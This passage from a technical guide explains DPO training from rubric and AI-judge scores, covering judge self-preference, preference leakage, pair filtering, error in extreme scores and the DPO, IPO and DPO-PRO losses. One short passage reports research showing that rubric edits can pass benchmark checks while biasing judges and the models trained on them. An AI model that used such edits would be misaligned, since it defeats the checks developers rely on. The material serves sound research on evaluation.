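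*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the reported self-preference is ordinary error. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. The paper's test replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measures how much less often the judge votes for it. When this control was applied to four earlier studies' methods, using 16 models, about half of the results lost statistical significance, and ordinary error accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

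Their experiments used older models and side-by-side comparisons, so the figure may not carry over to current judges that use rubrics. Pombal and colleagues partly address the objection by grouping the programming problems by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But the ratio for gpt-oss-120b was about 6 overall and only 1.1 on the hardest problems, so difficulty explains some of the effect.

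If a judge prefers writing from its own model family, the effect on DPO depends mostly on where the answers in each pair come from. In the checklist project, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged pairs in which both answers came from a smaller Qwen model. A general preference for Qwen's writing would raise both scores and leave their order much the same. If only one answer came from the judge's family, the same preference could decide which answer was labelled as better.

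### Preference leakage

A judge can also give inflated scores to a model because that model was trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. The term for this comes from *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The trained model picks up features of the data, such as its style and format, and the judge scores them highly.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The experimenters trained one copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, making each copy the student of the model that wrote them. Both large models then judged the two students against each other. If GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave that same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above that average. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two judges,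 each measured on its own student.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with other links between the judge and the training data:

| How the smaller model was trained | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
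| Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a more distant relative | 2.8% |
| DPO on pairs that the judge had labelled | 5.2% |

The low figure for DPO makes sense because the large model only chose between existing answers, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the student copies the large model's text. The result comes from one pair of judges, both now old. A policy that trains for longer on its judge's labels might also pick up more of the judge's preferences. Leakage varied with the judges too, and supervised fine-tuning produced almost none when the pair was GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

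The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises the author is a poor test. A small trained classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry a recognisable signature. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise found that giving different models' answers a uniform style reduced self-preference. A developer can test a judge by rewriting answers to change only their style. If the scores change a great deal, the judge is grading style.

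### Why a good accuracy figure is not enough

Developers often choose a scorer by its **preference accuracy**, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the benchmark's preferred answer higher. In the checklist project, accuracy did not predict which scorer would train the best policy. The researchers compared checklists with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which had learned to predict preferences without a written rubric. They measured each scorer's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, then trained a policy with DPO on its labels.

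| | RewardBench: difficult chat | RewardBench: reasoning | Policy: IFEval | Policy: FollowBench | Policy: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 77.3 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 89.9 | 98.1 | 76.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 97.3 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 80.7 | 88.5 | 78.6 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

The FollowBench figure is the share of prompts on which the policy met every constraint, and the AlpacaEval figure is its win rate against GPT-4, corrected for length. Skywork was much more accurate than the checklists on RewardBench, but the policy trained on its scores got worse at following instructions, while the policy trained on checklist scores improved. On AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness, the Skywork policy was clearly the best. The better scorer therefore depends partly on what the developer wants the policy to learn.

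An example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* suggests one reason for the mismatch. Two answers to a request for a sentence containing "dense" were both fine. The judge with a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6, but Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0. The project trained only on the 40% of pairs with the largest differences, so a scorer that exaggerates small differences could fill the training set with pairs like this one. A benchmark that records only which answer won would not detect the exaggeration.

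The checklists showed one real weakness on RewardBench, scoring 71.4 on its safety pairs against 93.0 for Skywork. The researchers warn that their method does not replace safety training.

Accuracy can also rise while the rubrics get worse. The extra training made ReVeR's rubrics less like the experts' but raised its average accuracy across 11 sets of test pairs from 68.1% to 69.1%. Editing a rubric's wording carries a similar risk. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits can pass a benchmark check yet lower the judge's agreement with a trusted reference on other data, and that the resulting bias can carry over into models trained with DPO.

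ReVeR's developers also used four scorers to train policies with DPO, and compared the policies' average results on several benchmarks. The untrained policy averaged 53.9:

| Scorer | Preference accuracy | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 63.9 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3 | 55.5 |
| ReVeR | 68.1 | 57.9 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 69.1 | 57.4 |

Here the two most accurate scorers produced the two best policies, but accuracy did not identify the better of those two. The order reversed under GRPO, where the further-trained version gave 57.4 and the original 56.6. With differences this small, a developer would learn more from training a small policy on each scorer's labels than from measuring accuracy more precisely.

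## Choosing which pairs to train on

A scorer gives each answer a number, but DPO trains on pairs, so the developer has to decide how many answers to sample for each prompt, which two to pair, and which pairs to discard. These decisions affect what the policy learns even if the scorer stays the same, because the policy learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

### Four recipes

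*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses the simplest method. The policy answers each prompt twice, with its word choice made more random so that the answers differ, and training uses only the 40% of pairs with the largest score gap on any single criterion.

ReVeR's developers and Liu and colleagues, who built LLM-jp-4, instead paired the best and worst of a larger sample.

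*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that financial firms put to European regulators. Two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.3 and Apertus, each answered every question. Three judge models from other families then compared both answers with the regulator's official answer and graded each from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

| Project | Answers per prompt | Conditions for keeping a pair | Pairs kept |
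|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 2, from the policy | Gap on any one criterion is among the largest 40% | 40% of pairs |
| ReVeR | 8, from the policy | Gap above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 20,407 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 4, from the policy | Best score above 6 out of 10, gap of at least 2, longer answer at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter | 154,561 for the smaller model |
| FinRegQA-EU | 2, from two other models | All three judges prefer the same answer, and at least one sees a gap of 1.5 or more | 359, from 2,134 questions |

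The projects used different policies, prompts and scorers, so a developer can't rank the recipes by comparing their results. But a developer can work out some effects of each filter in advance.

For a rubric with three hard rules, ReVeR's threshold of 0.05 mainly filters out pairs that tie on those rules. Passing one more rule is worth about 0.25, so a pair that differs by one rule survives unless the answer that passes fewer rules has an average principle score more than about 80 points higher. If the two answers tie on hard rules, their average principle scores must differ by about 20 points out of 100, which is sensible because the principle scores were the less reliable part of the scorer. The filter removed few pairs, since the 20,407 pairs came from about 21,600 prompts.

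The checklist project's filter keeps pairs in which one answer clearly fails a specific requirement, even if the overall scores are nearly tied. The earlier example with weighted averages of 75.5 and 78.2 has a 40-point gap on its least important criterion, so the filter might keep it, and the 2.7-point difference in averages would then decide which answer is labelled as preferred. A longer checklist also makes it more likely that a pair will have one large gap by chance.

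FinRegQA-EU's rule that one judge must score the two answers 1.5 apart has a similar weakness. A pair passes if one judge's scores differ by 1.5 and the others' differ by 0.1, whereas a threshold on the average gap would exclude it. The other condition, unanimity, is more useful because it removes pairs that one judge's quirks would have decided, but it cannot remove a preference that all three judges share. The judges agreed on 858 questions, or 40%. Three judges that picked at random would agree on 25%, although ties make unanimity harder for real judges.

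After DPO on the 359 pairs, a three-billion-parameter policy gained about 0.1 points on the judges' five-point scale, but its citations matched the official ones slightly less well (F1 fell from 0.245 to 0.229). Both changes are too small to mean much on 100 test questions, so strict filtering did not produce a clear improvement.

The length rule for LLM-jp-4 limits how much longer a chosen answer can be, but not how often it is longer. If every chosen answer were 40% longer than the rejected one, every pair would pass, and the policy could learn to write longer answers. A developer can check for this by counting how often the chosen answer is longer.

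Filters also change the mix of prompts. LLM-jp-4 can reason at low, medium or high effort before it answers. For the smaller model, one source of maths prompts yielded 5,000 pairs at low effort and 5,000 at medium, but only 874 at high. A likely reason is that longer reasoning often produced four correct answers with similar scores. Dropping such prompts is reasonable because they offer little to compare, but it leaves the training set with fewer examples of high-effort reasoning than the developer might expect.

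### Why extreme scores contain large errors

The highest-scoring of eight answers is probably good, but its score is probably too high, because a scoring error in an answer's favour helps it reach the top. The lowest score is probably too low for the same reason, so the gap between the two scores exaggerates the difference in quality.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose each score is the sum of two parts:

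score = quality + error

Suppose also that quality and error vary independently among the answers, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Each then has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1. Their variances add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest and lowest of eight values from a normal distribution are, on average, 2.85 standard deviations apart. The expected gap in score is therefore 2.85 × 1.41, or about 4.0. Quality accounts for half the variance in the scores, so on average it accounts for half of the gap, about 2.0, and the rest is error.

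The same calculation works for other ways of choosing pairs. A wrong label here means that the chosen answer is really the worse one:

| How the pair is chosen | Gap in score | Part due to quality | Part due to error | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two answers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Two answers, keeping the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps in total score | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 10% |
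| Best and worst of four | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11% |
| Best and worst of eight | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4% |

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers greatly reduces the number of wrong labels, but it also increases the difference in error between the two answers from 0.8 to 2.0. Random errors do limited harm because they favour different features in different pairs and tend to cancel out. But if the judge always overrates confident answers, this method puts more confident answers on the chosen side and more hesitant ones on the rejected side, and training can then strengthen the model's habit of sounding confident.

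The model assumes that scoring errors vary as much as quality does. A test in the ReVeR paper gives a rough check on this. Each scorer picked the best of 16 answers to prompts with requirements that a program can verify, and its improvement over a random answer was measured as a share of the improvement from a perfect choice. Under the model's assumptions, that share should be 1/√2, or 71%. ReVeR achieved 67% on IFEval and 55% on MulDimIF, another test of instruction-following, while the strongest competing scorer achieved 41% and 30%. The comparison is loose because real answers to such prompts don't follow a bell curve, but it suggests that many scorers have larger errors than the model assumes.

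Averaging repeated scores helps with part of the problem. Suppose half of the error variance is random, so that it changes each time the judge grades the answer, and half is systematic, so that it stays the same. Averaging 25 scores, as the checklist project does, reduces the random variance from 0.5 to 0.02. The total variance falls from 2 to 1.52, and the expected gap between the best and worst of eight falls to about 3.5. Quality now accounts for 1/1.52 of that gap, or about 2.3:

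| Part of the gap | One score per answer | Average of 25 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Systematic error | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Random error | 1.0 | less than 0.1 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.5 |

After averaging, the score gap between the two answers is smaller, but a larger share of it reflects a real difference in quality. The part due to systematic error grows slightly, because with less random error, an answer's rank depends more on both its quality and the judge's bias. Further averaging would change almost nothing, since the random error is already nearly gone. To change the gap further, the developer would have to change the judge, the rubric or the answers being compared.

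### How far apart the two answers should be

In the simple model, sampling more answers always helps. The best and worst of 200 would differ by about 3.9 in quality, almost twice as much as the best and worst of eight. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* by sampling between 5 and 200 answers per prompt from four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model without a written rubric. When they paired the best answer with the worst, larger samples did not steadily improve results on AlpacaEval and often made them worse.

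To find out which pairs worked better, Xiao and colleagues marked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the lowest score, the highest, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Choosing two of the seven gives 21 kinds of pair. They trained each model on each kind, which produced 84 policies.

The best results usually came from a chosen answer about two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected answer about two below it. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, these pairs gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. The win rate was only 34.6% when the pair was too close, with the chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer one above it. No kind of pair made a model worse than it was before DPO.

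It is unclear why the very worst answers are less useful. Xiao and colleagues suggest overfitting, because the policy learned to separate these pairs more completely than any others they tracked, yet did worse on new prompts. Another possible reason is that the lowest-scored of 200 answers is often badly broken, like the garbled Spanish translation in the checklist project. A policy can easily learn to avoid such text, but this helps little if it seldom writes that way.

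Xiao and colleagues used their finding to design a simpler recipe, in which the chosen answer is the best of the whole sample and the rejected answer is the worst of only five. They treat the worst of five as a substitute for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so a moderately bad rejected answer may be enough.

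With 400 answers per prompt, the recipe gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best answer with the worst. An earlier project had reached 48.2% with only five answers per prompt, so sampling 80 times as many gained about one percentage point. Most developers are therefore better off keeping the sample small. The lowest of eight scores is on average about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the recipes used for ReVeR and LLM-jp-4 seldom reach the extremes that caused trouble.

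The rule for LLM-jp-4 that the best answer must score above 6 assumes that a chosen answer should be good in itself, as well as better than the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives evidence that a difference in quality can be enough. In its main experiment, the policy was an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, and the chosen answers came from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. After DPO, the policy scored on average 0.4 points higher than the official Tülu 3 model, whose developers had used much stronger models to write chosen answers.

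In another run, the chosen answers came from a small Llama model that was worse than the policy at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The policy's accuracy on those problems still rose by 5.5 points. Evidently, training on weak chosen answers can improve a stronger policy if the rejected answers are even weaker.

A minimum score may therefore discard useful pairs, and Liu and colleagues did not report testing their threshold on its own. The case for a minimum is stronger on safety prompts, where the better of two harmful answers is still harmful. For those prompts, Liu and colleagues required the best answer to score above 3 out of 5 and to lead by at least one point.

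### When the two answers come from different models

Both answers in an on-policy pair come from the same model, so they have roughly the same style, and the policy cannot separate them by which model wrote them. The scores do not reflect this advantage. If one model writes most of the chosen answers and another writes most of the rejected ones, the policy can reduce its training error by imitating the first model's style, even if that style has nothing to do with quality.

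In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer financial questions by requesting data from software tools. Each attempt consisted of a series of requests and a final answer. For every question, they paired a reference attempt by one of three leading models, such as GPT-5.4, with an attempt by the policy, and kept the pair only if the reference was judged better.

As a result, every chosen attempt came from a leading model and every rejected one came from the policy. The filter made the labels more accurate, but it also discarded every pair in which the policy's attempt was better. Keeping those pairs, with the policy's attempt as the chosen one, would have trained the policy on some examples where the leading model's style lost.

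After DPO, average answer quality fell from the supervised fine-tuning level of 2.52 out of 5 to 2.35 for a model with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 1.93 to 2.71 for one with 32 billion. The larger model's share of attempts that ended without an answer also fell, from 43.9% to 5.8%. Finishing the task may be one of the easiest ways to tell a leading model's attempt from the policy's, and in this case it was also worth learning. Cao and colleagues attribute the smaller model's decline to its poorer choice of tools, which filled its limited context with unhelpful data. The experiment had no comparison with on-policy pairs, so it cannot show whether learning the leading model's style also contributed.

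Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, made that comparison for safety training. They used DPO to train six models on pairs from different sources, with the same 10,000 prompts each time. They then tested each policy on 100 requests designed to draw out harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of requests for which GPT-4o gave the answer its worst rating for harm, so lower is better. Three of the six models are shown:

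| Source of the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, the policy's own rejected | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| A larger model's answer chosen, the policy's own rejected | 50 | 62 | 68 |
| Best and worst answers from 11 models, picked by a reward model | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Original pairs labelled by people | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| Best and worst of the policy's own answers, picked by a reward model | 16 | 3 | 29 |

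On-policy pairs gave the safest policy for all six models by this measure. The source of the pairs had almost no effect on scores on five general benchmarks, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the difference in safety.

Wang and colleagues also tested how easily a simple classifier could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones. When one side of every pair came from GPT-4o and the other from the policy, the classifier separated them almost perfectly. The policy's training error fell nearly to zero within the first few steps, long before it could have learned much about safety. When both answers came from the policy, they were harder to separate, and the error fell slowly. Across the data sets, the safest policies came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. When the two sides were almost indistinguishable, the labels may have carried too little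 information about safety.

In the top two rows of the table, answers were labelled by author alone, without scoring, so the policy's own answer was rejected even when it was safe. Some of the harm in those rows may therefore come from wrong labels rather than from the source of the answers. The row for 11 models is a fairer test of mixing, because a reward model picked both answers, and there the disadvantage is much smaller. Wang and colleagues also used a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the policies trained on answers from 11 models were at least as safe as the on-policy ones for all six models. The evidence is strong against labelling answers by their author but weaker against scoring a mixed set.

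Removing one obvious difference in style may not solve the problem. In one set of pairs, the chosen answers were ones people had preferred and the rejected answers came from the policy. After training on these pairs, the policy gave the most harmful kind of answer to 51% of the test requests. The figure was 49% when the average lengths of the two sides were matched, 60% when stray formatting was removed, and 53% when only pairs with equally relevant answers were kept. A classifier like the one Wang and colleagues used is therefore a better check than a list of suspected differences. If it can pick out the chosen answers almost every time, the developer should find out what it is detecting before training on the pairs.

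A filter can also create an imbalance that was not in the original answers. In FinRegQA-EU, both models answered every question, but Llama 3.3 wrote 286 of the 359 chosen answers. A policy could have agreed with 80% of the labels just by favouring Llama's style. Rakhmasari and colleagues then deliberately damaged the rejected answers, for example by changing which law an answer cited or adding an invented claim. This gives the policy a difference that matters, but Llama still wrote most of the chosen answers. Another passage in the paper describes making each rejected answer by damaging a copy of the chosen one. That would remove the imbalance, since both answers would have the same author and differ only in the error.

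If the policy never meets a certain requirement, all eight of its answers will fail it, and no on-policy pair will contain an example that meets it. An answer from another model can supply one. It is safer to add that answer to the policy's own and let the scorer rank them all, keeping the pairs in which the outside answer loses as well as those in which it wins. The developer can then count how often each model appears on the chosen and rejected sides, and drop or add pairs until authorship no longer predicts the label.

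## Fitting the model: the DPO loss step by step

Once the pairs are fixed, the training program repeatedly adjusts the policy to lower a single number called the **loss**. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss in 2023 from a goal already used in reinforcement learning. The derivation explains what β controls and why much of the rubric's information never affects the policy.

### From a reward to a loss

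In the formulas below, x is a prompt and y is an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y in reply to x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model. The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good the answer is. The goal is to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over answers the policy generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), using the natural logarithm. Each answer therefore contributes its reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as the answer becomes more likely than it was before training.

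If the policy could take any probabilities at all, the best choice would be:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here exp(z) means e to the power z, and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* is the best policy because the goal equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

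Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Before training | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 18% | 43% |
| Second | 0.1 | 30% | 29% | 31% |
| Third | 0.2 | 20% | 53% | 26% |

With the smaller β, the third answer becomes the most likely. With the larger one, the policy stays close to where it started.

For real text, nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the formula round to give the reward:

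r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The **Bradley–Terry model**, a standard model of preference from 1952, uses only that difference. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

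The final step is to replace π* with the policy in training and ask how much probability it gives to the actual label. Writing y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Each logarithm is an answer's **log-ratio**. It is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began and negative if less likely. The quantity inside σ is the **margin**. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward, and it replaces the score from a separate reward model.

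### One pair by hand

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. The margin is 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has −3. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1:

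margin = 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5

loss = −log σ(0.5) = −log(0.622) = 0.474

The gradient, which tells the training program how to change the policy's parameters, has three parts:

β × σ(−margin) × (change that makes y_w more likely − change that makes y_l more likely)

The middle part is a weight. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and only 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the policy still orders wrongly or barely separates affect the update most. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weight. On a summarising task, the model trained this way wrote "when" over and over.

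The weight also shows how β restrains the policy. The two log-ratios above differ by 5. With β = 0.5, that gap gives a margin of 2.5, and the weight drops to 0.08. With a larger β, the weight falls after a smaller change in the policy, so the pair has less effect on further updates.

### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If they are −5 and −10, the margin is again 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss is again 0.474. Suppose the reference model gave each of the two answers a probability of 10%, which is far higher than for any real answer of normal length:

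| | Before training | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −5 and −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 10% | 73.9% | 0.07% |
| Rejected answer | 10% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| All other answers | 80% | 25.6% | 99.9% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

In the last column, the policy almost never generates the answer it was trained to prefer. Nearly all the probability has moved to answers the pair contains no information about.

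In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answer's probability **likelihood displacement**. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. Displacement can be harmless. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

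In their explanation, a model stores each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. Training on this pair moves the model's internal state towards "No" and away from "Never". The many features the two words share largely cancel out, and what remains can point towards a word with a different or even opposite meaning. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with high scores made the chosen answers less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict the effect.

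This matters for on-policy pairs, because two samples from one model are often alike. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, with refusals preferred to compliance and a reward model breaking ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer also prevented it, but refusal rates rose less. A rubric-scored data set could have the same problem if the answers in many of its pairs are nearly identical and differ on only one small criterion.

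In ordinary chat training, however, some fall in likelihood is normal, as Rafailov and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper on over-optimisation. If the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model writes, their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which cannot be positive, so moving away from the reference model makes those answers less likely on average. With on-policy pairs, the chosen answers are better than typical ones, so they can become more likely. If the developer has not filtered the pairs, the average log-likelihood of the rejected answers must then fall by at least as much on new prompts.

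In those experiments, summaries improved at first as the chosen answers became less likely, then got worse. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in chat models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The best results came at moderate likelihoods, not where the chosen answers were most likely and the rejected ones least likely. Policies that gave chosen answers a higher probability recalled facts better but wrote less varied text. Shi and colleagues measured quality with a reward model and Rafailov and colleagues with GPT-4, so both results depend on AI judges.

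The extra term that rewards the chosen answer's probability is common, and Llama 3.1 uses it. It adds −λ log π(y_w|x) to the loss, where λ sets its strength. Shi and colleagues found that the term made little difference to quality when it did not change the chosen answer's probability, and that pushing that probability too high could make results worse. The case for using the term is therefore strongest when the chosen and rejected answers are very similar, or when a fall in the chosen answer's probability could make the model give harmful answers.

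### What the loss leaves out

The formula does not include the scores, so every pair starts with the same loss and weight. The policy may end up with a larger margin on a pair with close scores than on one with a wide score gap, because the texts in the first pair are easier to tell apart.

The DPO loss also leaves out the separate criteria. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so DPO pushes up the total for the whole chosen answer, including any passage that lost marks, and pushes down the total for the whole rejected answer, including its good passages. In the sky example, training pushes against answer B's simple wording as well as its excessive length. Only other pairs in which the simply worded answer is chosen can correct this.

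### Labels that always point one way

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are uncertain. If 80% of people prefer answer A, the loss averaged over all of them is lowest at a margin of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. With β = 0.1, that margin puts the log-ratios 13.9 apart, and separating them further would raise the average loss.

A scorer usually gives each pair only one label, so the preferred answer wins 100% of the time in the training data. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, without ever reaching a minimum: it is 0.474 at a margin of 0.5, 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy for such a pair gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty, which was meant to keep the policy near the reference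 model, therefore no longer limits how far the policy can move.

The same thing can happen when the true preference is uncertain. If 80% of people prefer A but only three are asked, there is about a 51% chance that all three choose A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the older method is partly protected because its separate reward model never fits such labels perfectly, so it never gives infinite rewards. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

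Real training does not reach the extreme because it stops after a limited number of updates. The policy also uses the same parameters for all pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs partly cancel out. But if the judge favours confident answers in nearly every pair, few labels conflict, and β alone won't stop the policy from becoming more and more confident.

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, changes the goal. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1, so at some point the KL penalty outweighs any further gain. The loss for one pair becomes:

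loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, and τ takes the place of β. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has already reached it, so IPO stops widening the gap, whereas DPO would keep widening it with a weight of 0.38. If the gap grew to 8, IPO would reduce it.

Published versions of the IPO loss differ by a factor of 2, so developers who copy a value of β can get the wrong target gap. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) and Rafailov and colleagues (2024) set the target for β times the gap at 1, whereas Shi and colleagues set it at one half. A β of 0.1 therefore means a target gap of 10 in a program that uses the first version and 5 in one that uses the second.

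IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, because log-ratios of −5 and −10 also have a gap of 5 and give zero loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO limits the ratio between two answers but not how far each one moves from the reference model. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with both IPO and DPO. Still, in the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation.

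### Soft and graded labels

Another remedy is to give the training program the uncertainty that a one-way label hides. A **soft label** q is the estimated probability that the first answer is really better. The loss becomes a mixture:

loss = q × (loss if the first answer wins) + (1 − q) × (loss if the second wins)

At a margin of 0.5, the two losses are 0.474 and 0.974. If q is 0.8, the mixed loss is 0.574 and training continues to widen the margin. If q is 0.6, the mixed loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, so training narrows the margin instead.

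*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to get q from an AI judge. A developer can ask the judge repeatedly and count its choices, ask it for a number, or read the probabilities it gives to each verdict. The developer can also convert scores to q with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the natural choice for a rubric. If the developer divides the score gap by 10, the sky pair's 22-point lead gives q = 0.90 and a two-point lead gives 0.55. The divisor is a guess unless the developer fits it to human choices, for example by checking how often people prefer the higher-scoring response at different score gaps.

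Kim and colleagues' own method, **DPO-PRO**, assumes that q itself may be wrong. For each pair, it replaces q with the least favourable value within a set distance:

p = q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

The sign is whichever makes the current policy's loss larger, and p stays between 0 and 1. The setting ρ controls how much error to allow for. With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the square root is 0.13. If the policy already favours the first answer, training proceeds as if q were 0.67.

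The table below compares where training on a single pair would stop if the policy could fit that pair freely. Each number is the gap between the two log-ratios, with β and τ set to 0.1. The IPO column uses the target extended to soft labels, (2q − 1)/(2τ).

| Soft label q | DPO with soft labels | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 7.2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 14.2 | 4 |
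| 1.0 | no limit | no limit | 5 |

DPO-PRO teaches the model no preference when q is between about 0.35 and 0.65. When q is 1, the square root is zero and DPO-PRO makes no difference, so a developer who has only one-way labels gains nothing from it. IPO still sets a limit in that case.

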